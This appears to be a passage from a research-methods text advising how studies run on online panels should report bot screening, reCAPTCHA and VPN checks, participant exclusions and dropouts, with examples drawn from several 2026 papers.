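
*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) shows that a paper can report its checks briefly. It surveyed about 1,800 people in the United States and about 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Prolific's bot check flagged no Americans and two Britons. A reCAPTCHA score below 0.5 flagged 15 Americans and one Briton, and a separate check found four people using a VPN. Only reCAPTCHA flagged the 15 Americans, which is a good reason to list each check separately. A cooperation study should also break these numbers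 down by condition.

Researchers should also report when they can't carry out a planned exclusion. *The As-If Machine* (2026) preregistered exclusions for failed attention checks, use of a mobile device and unusually fast completion, among other reasons. The paper reports that the team didn't record reCAPTCHA scores in the first study or in most of the second, so they could apply that exclusion to only some participants.

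Reports should also distinguish people who never qualified, people who quit and people whom the researcher removed. Cuskley and Sulik point out that 373 of the 529 "participants" behind Webb and Tangney's alarming figure never completed the study. Most of them were ineligible or had failed a quiz about the consent form.

Publishing the exact checks can help bot owners evade them, and Lin calls for norms that balance openness against this risk. One solution is to register the full rule privately before the study and release it after data collection ends.

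Decisions that the researchers' own software made for absent players need the same treatment as bots, though researchers already know which decisions these are. A condition that loses more players than another will also contain more of these decisions, which can create a false effect just as unequal shares of bots do. The published data should keep these decisions and all flagged players, clearly marked, so that other researchers can check whether a different rule changes the result.
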